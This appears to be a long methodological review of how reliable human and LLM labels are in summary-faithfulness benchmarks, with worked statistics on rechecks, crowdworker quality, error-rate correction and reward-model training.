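DeFacto is a dataset made to study how human feedback can help revise summaries. Its annotators explained what was wrong with each inconsistent summary. Explanations that miss some errors can still help with revision, but testing a checker requires a full list. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues therefore rechecked 1,650 randomly chosen summaries, 500 of which DeFacto had labelled consistent.

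The researchers had GPT-4o propose as many errors as it could find in each summary, then judged the proposals themselves. They had told GPT-4o in the prompt that the summary was inconsistent, so false suggestions were likely. If they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right, they removed the summary. Their published counts imply the following results for the 500 supposedly consistent summaries.

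| Result | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still consistent | 284 | 56.8% |
| Contained an error | 128 | 25.6% |
| Removed as undecidable | 88 | 17.6% |

For most examples, only one researcher judged the suggestions. For a sample of 150 examples, two people judged them independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. That figure includes suggestions that matched errors already described in DeFacto, which are presumably easier to confirm than new ones. The freelancers in StorySumm showed that a plausible suggestion can persuade a reader that a correct statement is wrong, so some of the 128 may be mistakes.

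The procedure can also miss errors that both DeFacto's annotators and GPT-4o overlooked. These probably stayed in the data, because the researchers added new errors mainly by reviewing GPT-4o's suggestions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain. Their later tests suggest that these are often true details that the source does not contain, which made up 102 of the 150 GPT-4o misses they examined. For example, a summary might name the asteroid Ryugu when the article mentions only "an asteroid". When people replaced such true additions with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false ones.

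GPT-4o seems to accept such details because they match facts from its training. They are errors under a strict definition of faithfulness, but human readers who know the same facts may overlook them too. The 128 may therefore leave out many details that are true but not in the source.

### What a perfect checker would score

If the recheck is right, a perfect checker would flag 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto labels consistent. Under DeFacto's original labels, these flags would count as false alarms, a rate of 25.6%. Even if the checker also caught every summary that DeFacto labels inconsistent, its balanced accuracy would be only 87.2%, the average of 100% and 74.4%.

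The 88 undecidable summaries could lower the checker's balanced accuracy further. If it flagged half of them, it would have 172 apparent false alarms and a balanced accuracy of 82.8%.

In StorySumm, Subbiah and colleagues scored the same automatic checker against two sets of labels. The checker uses a method from *FABLES* in which ChatGPT splits a summary into claims and GPT-4 judges each one, and the summary passes if every claim does. It was the best automatic checker they tested on all 96 summaries, and it passed 51 of them. The table shows its results against the freelancers' labels and against the fuller labels that merged several groups' findings. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

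| | Freelancers' labels | Merged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Passed summaries that were faithful | 40 of 51 (78%) | 26 of 51 (51%) |
| Flagged summaries that were unfaithful | 24 of 45 (53%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.1% | 65.3% |

The checker's precision in passing summaries as faithful fell from 0.78 to 0.51, because 14 of the summaries it had passed turned out to contain errors. Someone who used it to decide which summaries to publish would have trusted it far too much. But its flags were more accurate under the merged labels, because 11 of its 21 apparent false alarms were on summaries with errors that the freelancers had missed.

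Much of the fall in precision occurred because fewer summaries counted as faithful under the new labels. The precision of a checker that passed every summary would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.38. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the new labels did not show that the checker was much worse than it had seemed at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

The merged labels changed how the checker compared with people. The authors' own verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 68.7% against the freelancers' labels, so the checker appeared almost as good as the authors. The authors scored 85.8% against the merged labels, which their verdicts had helped determine.

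The choice of checker mattered even more for the error rate a researcher would report. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, classified 18% of the summaries as faithful, while the language model Mixtral, prompted to reason before answering, classified 97% as faithful.

### Labels that flag too much

In DeFacto and StorySumm, the main problem was that people had missed errors, but supported text can also be wrongly labelled unsupported. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, several of which contain summaries. Among the CNN/DailyMail examples, the number labelled as supported by the source rose from 47 to 62, and the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. They set another 12 aside as ambiguous.

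The crowdworkers in *Real-World Summarization*, who marked errors in short hotel descriptions written by a language model, also flagged too many passages. Experts at the company checked a sample and found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The workers overflagged more when the source texts were longer, even though the instructions encouraged them to search by keyword.

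Seo and colleagues chose which examples to recheck by comparing human labels with the verdicts of four language models. If at least one model's verdict differed from the label, three further automatic judges assessed that model's reasoning. Two of the paper's authors then examined each of the 344 remaining examples.

| Outcome | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 117 | 6.7% |
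| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Label right, model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Nobody reviewed the other 1,405 examples, so any mistakes the models shared with the annotators remained. Seo and colleagues had also discarded a large share of the original material before this stage, mostly statements too vague to verify, such as one beginning with an unexplained "this". They warn that the combined 16% should not be generalised to the full datasets. *FaithLens* (2025), which uses the cleaned examples to test newer models, nevertheless presents the figures as error rates for the original benchmarks.

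The kinds of mistake a recheck finds depend on how it selects examples. Asking a model for errors in summaries labelled consistent, as in the DeFacto study, can only find errors that annotators missed. Reviewing cases where a model disagrees with annotators can find both missed errors and wrongly flagged ones, but if the model is more lenient than the annotators, most corrections will be to wrongly flagged errors.

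This selection may also affect which checkers rank highest after the cleaning. MiniCheck ranked second of nine checkers before the cleaning, ahead of OpenAI's o1, but afterwards it ranked fifth and o1 ranked second. Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that bad labels distort rankings, and they left the four models that had selected the examples out of the comparison. But o1 and the other large language models may tend to judge summaries the same way as those four. If so, removing or correcting labels that conflict with large models' judgments would help them more than it helps MiniCheck, even if every correction is right.

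### Oversight or ambiguity

Some disagreements end as soon as one reader shows another the relevant passage. For example, a reader who took "Her heart was mine" in StorySumm's valentine story as purely romantic could see the mistake from the rest of the story. In other cases, readers still disagree after both have seen all the evidence.

Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 ambiguous examples by the main source of doubt.

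| Source of doubt | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The source gives part of a name and the statement gives all of it |
| Language | 29.6% | A word is vague or has several meanings |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The source has "H₂O" and the statement has "water" |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The source has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Many cases of the first kind depend on how much a reader may infer. One article in DeFacto reported that "the time came" for the astronaut Chris Hadfield's departure from the International Space Station, and the summary said he had left. Most readers would probably infer he had, but the sentence could also mean he was about to leave. Vague wording causes a different problem. Another summary called an accident "serious", while the article said the injured people needed hospital treatment. Rereading the article won't settle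 how bad an accident must be to count as serious.

When judging a statement requires outside knowledge, the label may depend on who judges it. One of Seo and colleagues' examples requires the reader to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. A football fan would accept the statement, but someone else might reasonably say that the article doesn't support it. With figurative and promotional language, it can be unclear whether there is a factual claim at all. The instructions for *Real-World Summarization* allowed phrases such as "a local gem", although the source didn't describe the hotel that way.

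Clearer instructions would settle some of these cases by stating whether annotators may round numbers, use common knowledge or ignore praise. But researchers can't write a rule for every vague word, and even with a rule about inference, annotators must still judge how likely an inference has to be.

Disagreement alone does not show that a case is ambiguous. Two authors examined each of Seo and colleagues' 344 examples and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. They rechecked 171 examples to rule out simple mistakes and counted those still in dispute as ambiguous. That group would include ordinary errors if one of the two had still overlooked something.

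### FaithBench's intermediate labels

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected ten language models' summaries of the same short passages, choosing passages on which automatic checkers often disagreed. Annotators marked each doubtful stretch of text with one of three labels instead of a yes or no.

- *Unwanted* means a clear hallucination that is not benign. It contradicts the passage, or is neither supported by it nor true.
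- *Benign* means that the passage does not support the text, but common sense, reasoning or general knowledge does, so a reader would accept it.
- *Questionable* means that people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

A summary with no marks counted as consistent. Any other summary took the worst label given to any part of it. The table shows the share of each of three models' summaries that count as hallucinated, depending on which labels one includes.

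| | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

GPT-4o does best if benign additions are acceptable, and GPT-3.5 Turbo does best if they count as errors. Under the stricter standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth of the ten models to joint seventh because it often added details that were supported by outside knowledge but missing from the passage. A single yes/no label would not have shown why its rank changed. The passages were deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

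Annotators found the intermediate labels hard to apply consistently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for consistent against unwanted summaries, but fell to 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category and benign ones counted as consistent. Both figures were measured after a round of discussion. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues encouraged annotators to keep their labels if they were confident, but the low initial agreement suggests that many disagreements were oversights rather than real differences of opinion.

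"Benign" and "questionable" also differ in that only "questionable" marks doubt about whether the source supports the text. An annotator can be certain that a detail is missing from the source and still call it "benign" because it is true. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, that detail is clearly an error.

### How well current checkers perform

In the original FaithBench results, no automatic checker exceeded 58% balanced accuracy, close to the 50% expected from chance. Bao and colleagues had selected passages on which several of the same checkers disagreed, which guaranteed low scores for at least some of them. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) left out the benign and questionable summaries and tested newer checkers. The best score on FaithBench was 69%, and the best average across four datasets was 77%, for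 GPT-4o. Several members of both teams worked at Vectara, which makes one of the checkers.

OpenAI's o3-mini did much better on FaithBench, reaching 84% balanced accuracy, when it also saw human annotations of the other nine summaries of the same article. The improvement may come partly from seeing which mistakes the article tends to cause and partly from learning how strict these annotators were. The method can help compare new summarisers on articles that people have already annotated, but it can't help check a summary of a new document.

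Tamber and colleagues also report that when this checker had to answer yes or no on the unclear cases, it flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones. Neither result is clearly right or wrong. If a benchmark had forced these summaries into two categories, the checker's score on them would have depended largely on the rule for assigning questionable and benign summaries to those categories.

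Models score higher on other tests, including the one on long conversations by Zhou and colleagues. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements) of 88.7 on the data that Seo and colleagues had cleaned. These results don't form a trend, because FaithBench contains cases selected for difficulty, while Seo and colleagues removed unclear ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that accuracy varied greatly between datasets, although newer and larger models generally did better.

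The checkers in the StorySumm and DeFacto studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence of what models can do in late 2026. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a study of how faithfully models report input data, includes a more recent comparison. The researchers labelled 540 examples to refine the checkers' prompt and another 108 to test it. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both sets, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but was too expensive to use for the whole study. Because the comparison used one team's labels on one task, it doesn't show how these models would do on subtle errors in stories.

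Wrong labels become a bigger problem as checkers improve. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the rate in the random sample for *TRUE*, and a checker makes mistakes independently of the annotators. If the checker is wrong 20% of the time, it will disagree with 26% of the labels, and the label will be wrong in about three in ten of those cases. If the checker is wrong 5% of the time, it will disagree with 14% of the labels, and the label will be wrong in about two thirds of those cases. Its measured accuracy would then be 86%, although its true accuracy is 95%.

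### One label or a range of judgments

Researchers can settle disagreements and publish one label, or publish how many annotators chose each label. *Real-World Summarization* took the second approach for 120 hotel descriptions. After removing people who failed an attention check, it had 19 to 22 judgments of each description. It compared automatic scores with the percentage of annotators who saw an error, so a checker could get credit for giving a middling score to a description that divided annotators.

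The main argument for a single label is that many errors are visible only to careful readers. If one annotator in five notices that the swimming-pool summary has the wrong closing date, the other four have made a mistake, and keeping their votes would wrongly record the summary as only 20% unfaithful. Anyone deciding whether to publish a summary also needs a yes or no.

A single label makes a case look certain even when informed readers still disagree. If three people discuss whether an accident was "serious", another three might reach the opposite verdict, and a checker whose answer matched the second group's would be marked wrong. Removing unclear cases, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues did, avoids this but makes the benchmark easier than real work, in which a checker can't skip such summaries. Keeping the range of judgments represents the disagreement more accurately but requires many annotators.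 With only three, the share choosing a given label can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and one person's choice can move a case from one value to the next.

The two approaches work best in sequence. Annotators would first judge alone, then see the passages others cited for and against each flag, and then judge again without discussion. In the swimming-pool example, everyone should now flag the wrong date, so that summary can have one label. If another summary says the council found the repairs too expensive, annotators may still disagree about whether to accept that inference after reading the same sentence about the cost, and the benchmark should record the split for that statement.

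## Experts and crowdworkers compared across the studies

How much rechecking a benchmark needs depends partly on who labelled it. Six studies compared crowdworkers' judgments of faithfulness with those of people the researchers trusted more, and the results range from no correlation to nearly perfect agreement. Agreement in the table is kappa or alpha unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Who counted as expert | How the researchers screened crowdworkers | Unit judged | Agreement within each group | Result against the reference |
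|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues (SummEval) | Three people who had written about summarisation | 97% approval, 10,000 approved tasks | Whole summary, 1 to 5 | Crowd 0.49; experts 0.41, then 0.71 after rechecking | Correlation near 0 |
| Falke and colleagues | Two people from the researchers' lab | No special training | Sentence | Crowd 0.65 | Kappa 0.65 with three workers, 0.74 with nine |
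| Pagnoni and colleagues (FRANK) | One "domain expert" | Tutorial, 85% on a test, continuing checks | Sentence | Crowd 0.58 | Kappa 0.86 |
| Krishna and colleagues (LongEval test) | Freelancers who write professionally | "Master's" qualification, 90% approval | Clause, half of them altered | Crowd 0.15; freelancers 0.71 | Crowd 62% correct; freelancers 90% |
| Subbiah and colleagues (StorySumm) | Three of the authors | None described | Whole summary | Authors 0.27 before discussion | Crowd passed 97% of summaries, freelancers 64%, authors 45% |
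| Deng and colleagues | Three graduate students in language processing | English test resembling the task | Sentence, checked against one section of a novel | Crowd 0.47 (AC1) | Majority matched 67.8% of labels |

"Expert" means something different in almost every study. LongEval used Upwork freelancers as its trusted judges, but StorySumm used them as ordinary annotators and found their labels incomplete. Of 44 papers in the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 13 used graduate students or researchers to judge the long summaries, nine used MTurk workers and two used Upwork freelancers. Eleven gave no details about their annotators.

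Small differences in the agreement column mean little. For FRANK's labels, Pagnoni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58, Laban and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53, and Lee and colleagues report an alpha of 0.63. The three papers presumably selected or grouped the same labels differently.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The last column mixes several statistics, which makes the studies harder to reconcile. Converted to kappa, the accuracies in LongEval's test are 0.24 for the MTurk workers and 0.80 for the freelancers. StorySumm's MTurk workers seem to have flagged one summary out of 33, and even if that flag was right, their kappa with the final reference is only 0.02.

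In both SummEval and StorySumm, the crowd's labels barely predicted what the more careful judges found, so the two studies don't really conflict. The results that need explaining are the 0.65 from Falke and colleagues and the 0.86 from FRANK.

This is partly because the errors were easier to spot. Both studies used short news articles and summarization programs from before 2021. More than a tenth of the errors that Pagnoni and colleagues recorded were sentences too garbled to mean anything, which hardly anyone would miss. StorySumm's language models wrote fluently, and many of their errors concerned small details in stories that mislead readers. FRANK's figure is also higher because it combines a source full of errors with one that had few. But the trained workers still did well after allowing for that, so how the researchers chose and prepared them probably mattered too.

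### Screening and training

High approval ratings did not identify good judges. The workers in SummEval had high ratings, as did the LongEval workers who scored 62%. An English test was not enough in Deng and colleagues' study either. The tests that seem to have worked had workers do the task itself, and both FRANK and LongEval set the pass mark at 85%.

LongEval applied that pass mark only to freelancers, and six of the nine passed. All six were native or bilingual English speakers with degrees. Krishna and colleagues rehired three of them for the biomedical papers because these three had experience reading such articles. The MTurk workers took the same test, but the researchers judged them by their average score as a group and abandoned the platform.

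If the average was 62%, every worker may have been right 62% of the time, in which case hardly any would pass a reasonably long test. Or perhaps three in ten were as accurate as the freelancers and the rest were guessing, since 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%. Plenty of workers would then have passed. FRANK's success with MTurk workers makes something like the second possibility more plausible, at least for news. Pagnoni and colleagues report how many workers they blocked during the work, but not how many failed the test beforehand, so it isn't clear how rare good judges were.

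Selecting workers because they agree with one another is riskier than testing them on known answers. In StorySumm, the MTurk workers marked nearly everything as faithful, so filtering by agreement would have removed any who noticed errors. SummEval's workers show that even moderate agreement does not guarantee accurate judgments.

It is also uncertain how much FRANK's tutorial helped, because the workers who passed the test after it may have learned to find errors from it or may already have been good at finding them. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the tutorial to a random half of the applicants, testing everyone, and comparing the pass rates.

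### Smaller units

RoSE gives the clearest evidence that agreement depends on what annotators are asked, because the same pool of workers agreed far more when judging single facts than when giving ratings. It is less clear whether judging smaller units also helps people find more errors.

In StorySumm, four Upwork freelancers judged the 33 older summaries as wholes, and three others later judged the same summaries sentence by sentence. The first group found 12 of the 25 unfaithful summaries and the second found 15. The difference could be due to chance, and the comparison favours the second group because Subbiah and colleagues automatically counted that group's flags as correct when they built the reference. The second group's kappa of 0.85 on sentences would suggest a much bigger improvement.

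Summaries of long documents are also hard to judge in small units. Lee and colleagues had MTurk workers match a list of key facts to the sentences of a summary, which doesn't require reading the source. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.61 and 0.80 for the four kinds of short source, but between 0.41 and 0.56 for the five kinds of long source. Across all nine, agreement on this task correlated at 0.89 with agreement on faithfulness. So something other than the amount of reading makes these summaries hard to judge. It could be technical language or having more facts to compare, since the researchers drew up about 14 candidate facts for a long text and eight for a short one.

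### Time and pay

Some crowdworkers had barely enough time to read the material, let alone check it. Tang and colleagues' workers took about 20 minutes for five articles and 20 summaries. The CNN/DailyMail articles are about 800 words long and the summaries about 60, so workers had to read some 5,200 words at 260 words a minute, which is about as fast as most adults read when they are not checking anything. The BBC articles and summaries are shorter, and if workers also took 20 minutes for the same number of those, they needed to read only about 130 words a minute. The extra time may be one reason agreement was higher on the BBC summaries, though those summaries also differed more in quality.

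In StorySumm, Subbiah and colleagues worked more slowly, reporting that their own labelling took about ten hours in total. They covered 63 words a minute if each of the three authors spent ten hours, or about 190 if that was their combined time. Both figures include time spent on discussions.

Higher pay seems to help only if it rewards careful work. Gillick and Liu got worse results when they paid more per task, while FRANK's bonuses for passing its ongoing checks coincided with far fewer blocked workers. Of the evidence in these studies, the bonuses come closest to isolating a single cause, but they may only have made workers more attentive, not better at finding subtle errors.

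A flat fee can discourage care, even among freelancers. StorySumm's freelancers got $100 each for 96 summaries. Reading the stories and summaries once, at 240 words a minute, would take about 2.6 hours, which works out to $38 an hour, while spending ten hours on the work would bring that down to $10 an hour. Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers by the hour for the time they took, including those who ran half an hour to an hour over the estimate, so rereading the source didn't lower their hourly rate. Nobody has tested whether this difference in pay affected the labels.

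Hourly pay alone is a poor guide to annotation quality. SummEval's crowdworkers earned about $12 an hour, while the graduate students who produced the reference labels for Zhou and colleagues earned $8, which was above the local minimum wage.

### Discussion, and experts who cannot be wrong

In SummEval, StorySumm and the study by Deng and colleagues, the experts rechecked or discussed their labels and the crowdworkers did not. Some of the experts' apparent advantage may therefore come from this second look rather than from expertise. StorySumm mentions its experts' discussions when it reports that they found the most errors. A fairer comparison would use the experts' first labels or give crowdworkers a second round too.

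In every comparison in the table, more than one factor differs. SummEval kept the summaries and instructions the same, but its two groups differed in background and whether they rechecked their scores. FRANK differs from Falke and colleagues' study in training, sources and how it combined votes. LongEval's screening test is the best controlled comparison, because both groups judged altered clauses without discussion and the researchers knew the answers. The groups still differed in platform, professional background and probably pay.

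LongEval's test is also the only one of the six comparisons in which the trusted judges could be shown wrong in both directions. When the experts' labels are the reference, every disagreement is scored as a crowdworker error. In FRANK, the expert and the majority of three workers disagreed on roughly a dozen of 201 sentences. If another reader agreed with the workers on half of these, the workers' majority would be just as accurate as the expert.

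StorySumm's merged reference includes 11 unfaithful summaries that the unassisted freelancers found and the authors missed. If the authors' labels had remained the reference, the freelancers' judgments on all 11 would have counted as false alarms.

### Changes on Mechanical Turk

The evidence that crowd labels have become worse comes mainly from research that isn't about summaries. Subbiah and colleagues cite *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* (2023), by Marshall and colleagues, as showing that the quality of responses fell dramatically over a decade and that most responses are now unusable. Responses from the four MTurk workers in Subbiah and colleagues' own study were similarly poor.

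The studies in the table can't confirm a decline in the quality of crdworkers' work, because the tasks also changed. The later studies used longer documents or novels, and their summaries came from better programs. Gillick and Liu found that careless work was already common in 2010. Measuring a trend would require giving the same summaries and instructions to new workers every few years.

Workers can now paste the article and the summary into a chatbot and submit its answer. The labels for FRANK, SummEval and Falke and colleagues' study date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their workers could not have used it. In later datasets, a yes/no label does not show whether the worker or a chatbot made the judgment.

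Copying can improve the labels and still make them misleading. Suppose half the statements in a test are false. Honest workers judge 62% of statements correctly, as in LongEval, and a chatbot judges 80% correctly. Nobody's mistakes depend on anyone else's, except that half of the workers copy the chatbot. With three workers per statement:

- The average kappa between two workers rises from 0.06 to 0.34, because two people who both copy always agree.
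- The majority label is correct 77% of the time, compared with 68% if nobody copies.
- The chatbot matches 88% of the majority labels, although it is right only 80% of the time.
- Another model that is also right 80% of the time, but makes different mistakes, matches only 66%.

When at least two of the three workers copied the chatbot's answer, that answer is the label, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that three people confirmed it. Adding more workers doesn't help if they also copy. The labels would also make one of two equally good models look far better than the other.

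The usual attention checks are unlikely to catch annotators who consult a language model. A current model would easily spot the altered sentences that FRANK used. Lee and colleagues made 20% of their tasks checks with known answers, which can identify people who always accept the verdict the interface displays, but not people who consult a better model. More effective checks would use statements that popular models tend to misjudge, such as true details that the source doesn't contain. Annotators who repeatedly made the same mistakes as one model would be worth a closer look, though some honest annotators make those mistakes too.

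Researchers acting as experts also see model output. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro list the key facts in each conversation and then reject some of its own choices. Four of the researchers, working in pairs, reviewed 4,759 rejected facts with the model's reasons. Their kappa was 0.60, and both members of a pair restored 1,659 of the facts. They judged importance, not faithfulness, but their agreement has the same weakness as that of assisted crowdworkers, because both reviewers in a pair had read the same reasons.

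### What the labels cost

Published fees allow a rough comparison of what one person was paid per judgment, excluding platform charges. Falke and colleagues paid about 7 cents per sentence of a news summary. StorySumm's freelancers earned about 18 cents per sentence. In LongEval, a median of 41 seconds per clause at $15 to $16.50 an hour comes to between 17 and 19 cents. *FABLES* paid readers of whole novels about $1.65 per claim but did not pay them to read the books.

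Crowdworkers are therefore cheaper per judgment, but not necessarily per correct label. If workers are 62% accurate and make independent mistakes, matching one freelancer who is 90% accurate takes a majority vote of 27 workers. At SummEval's $12 an hour and the same speed as the freelancer, the 27 workers would cost about 20 times as much. The 90% may overstate freelancers' accuracy before selection, but matching even a 77% accurate freelancer would take nine workers. Since LongEval's workers tended to make the same mistakes, more workers would be needed in both cases.

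Screening adds slightly to the cost of freelancers. Krishna and colleagues paid all nine candidates $15 an hour for the test, including the three they rejected.

Expert labels often appear to cost nothing because a paper's own authors do the labeling. StorySumm's expert labeling took ten hours. At the $20 an hour that Krishna and colleagues paid people with research experience, it would have cost $200 if that was the combined time, or $600 if each author spent ten hours. The three freelancers who judged the same summaries sentence by sentence cost $300. So experts may not cost much more than freelancers on a small dataset, and the harder problem is finding enough experts for a large one.

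Neither experts nor crowdworkers are affordable at the scale on which researchers now test summarisers. Zhou and colleagues spent about $2,300 on language models to write 50,400 summaries and process the 1.1 million facts in them. Having three people check every fact, at 17 cents per check, would have cost over $500,000. They had people verify only 2,625 facts.

### When screened crowdworkers are enough

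Crowdworkers can provide usable labels for short, plainly written sources if they pass a test on the task itself and judge one sentence or fact at a time. The test should include subtle errors as well as swapped names and negations. Crowdworkers can also adequately rank programs that differ a lot if many different workers take part.

Crowdworkers are a poor choice when the source is long or easy to misread, when errors are rare, or when the labels will be used to evaluate a checker that may be better than the workers. Freelancers with a suitable background are a better starting point in these cases, but StorySumm's freelancers also missed many errors, so a second group should review the summaries that the first group passed.

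Researchers can test a group of workers by having more careful readers recheck a sample, but the sample has to contain enough unfaithful summaries. If 5% of summaries are unfaithful, a random sample of 200 will include about ten. Workers who caught eight of those ten might catch from 44% to 97% of unfaithful summaries in general (the 95% confidence interval). Getting 50 unfaithful summaries would take a sample of about 1,000, which three freelancers could check for around $3,100 at StorySumm's rates.

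## Human labels as the standard for overseeing AI systems

Developers overseeing a summariser can use human labels to estimate how often it makes errors, to train it to make fewer, and to test programs that check its output or help people check it. When annotators miss an error, the estimated error rate is too low, training can reward the summariser for the error, and a program that correctly flags it is marked wrong.

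### Correcting an error rate for missed errors

Developers can correct the share of summaries that annotators flag if they know how often annotators miss errors and how often they raise false alarms. The false alarms enter through *specificity*, the share of faithful summaries that annotators pass. Some flags fall on unfaithful summaries that annotators catch, and the rest on faithful ones that they flag by mistake:

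flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' answers. The formula requires judges who do better than chance, because its denominator is zero if they flag faithful and unfaithful summaries at the same rate.

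Suppose 30% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and annotators have a recall of 0.58, like StorySumm's freelancers, and raise no false alarms. They flag 17.4% of the summaries, and dividing by 0.58 recovers the 30%. In the next version of the model, 30% of summaries are still unfaithful, but the errors are subtler and recall falls to 0.40. Annotators now flag only 12%, so the error rate seems to have fallen by almost a third. Correcting the 12% with the old recall gives 20.7%, still well below the true 30%.

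False alarms push the other way, and they matter most when errors are rare. The table keeps recall at 0.58.

| True error rate | Flagged, with no false alarms | Flagged, if annotators wrongly flag 5% of faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.4% | 20.9% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| 3% | 1.7% | 6.6% |

In the last column, the flagged rate is too low for a poor summariser and too high for a good one. The two mistakes cancel out when the true rate is about 11%.

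The correction depends on the recall figure, which is imprecise. StorySumm's recall of 0.58 is based on 60 unfaithful summaries, of which 35 were caught, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.46 to 0.70. A flagged rate of 17.4% could therefore mean a true rate of 25% to 38%, before accounting for sampling error in the flagged rate. If StorySumm contains errors that every group missed, the true recall was lower than estimated.

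Lee, Zeng and colleagues measure an automatic judge's error rates on examples that people have labelled, and they treat the human labels as the truth. If 30% of summaries contain errors and those people catch 58% of them, even a perfect correction of the judge's verdicts would give an estimate of 17.4%.

Even when human labels are taken as the truth, the corrected figures can be imprecise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Their 95% intervals for a model's win rate were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven judges they examined there, estimating the rate directly from the human labels would have been more precise. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better than the direct estimate.

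When a language model judge flags no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found, and it flagged nothing on one set of cases. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, which is slightly too strong. If a judge reliably caught 20% of errors and flagged none of 1,000 summaries, the true error rate would be below about 1.5%. But if the judge never catches a certain kind of error, no number of unflagged summaries can rule that kind out.

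### When recall differs between models

A developer who compares two summarisers can get badly wrong results by measuring a judge's recall and specificity once and using them for both. Fiedler (2026) demonstrates this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He had a language model, Mistral Large, judge two smaller models' answers to test questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5.

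| Method | Gemma 3 compared with Qwen 2.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.8 points ahead | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 12.7 behind | 17.3 to 7.9 behind |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | 33.0 behind | 49.3 to 19.4 behind |
| Corrected, separate error rates | 0.2 behind | 63.5 behind to 52.8 ahead |

The correction made a wrong answer worse because the judge was close to guessing on Gemma 3's answers. The formula divides by recall plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler also tried a method that starts from correct labels for each model's own answers and uses the judge only to reduce noise. This method put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5.

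The subtler summariser in the earlier example poses a milder form of the same problem. The developer would need careful new labels for the new version's summaries to discover that recall had fallen from 0.58 to 0.40, but automatic judging is meant to make such labels unnecessary.

### Random mistakes and shared blind spots in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers train the summariser to write text that the reward model scores highly.

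Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this to summaries of Reddit posts. They hired contractors at an hourly rate instead of using MTurk, and gave them frequent feedback. Labellers and researchers still preferred the same summary in only 77% of comparisons, and two researchers agreed in 73%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement among the researchers rose to 95% after discussion. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) urges caution about that figure, for much the same reasons that apply to SummEval's second round.

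On one model's summaries, the best reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. It agreed with a labeller 70% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time. These choices were about overall quality, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone judged faithfulness.

Disagreement on this scale does not necessarily ruin training. Suppose labellers compare plain, faithful summaries with summaries that add an invented motive. If they notice the invention but pick the wrong summary by accident 20% of the time, the faithful summaries still win 80% of comparisons, and over thousands of comparisons the reward model can learn to score them higher. Now suppose labellers overlook the invention and like the extra detail, so the unfaithful summaries win 70% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons will then only train the reward model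 more reliably to score summaries with invented motives higher.

Training on labels also changes which errors are left. As a crude stand-in for training, suppose a developer keeps only the summaries that annotators pass. Of 1,000 summaries, 200 have obvious errors and another 100 have subtle ones. If annotators catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, with no false alarms, the developer keeps 20 summaries with obvious errors and 90 with subtle ones.

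| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,000 | 810 |
| With obvious errors | 200 | 20 |
| With subtle errors | 100 | 90 |
| True error rate | 30% | 13.6% |
| Recall of a new group of equally good annotators | 63% | 25% |
| Share that this group flags | 19% | 3.3% |

The summaries improved, but the true error rate fell by about half while the flagged rate fell by more than four fifths. Correcting the new flagged rate of 3.3% with the old recall gives about 5%, still far below the true error rate of 13.6%. Recall drops here because most of the errors that annotators can see are gone.

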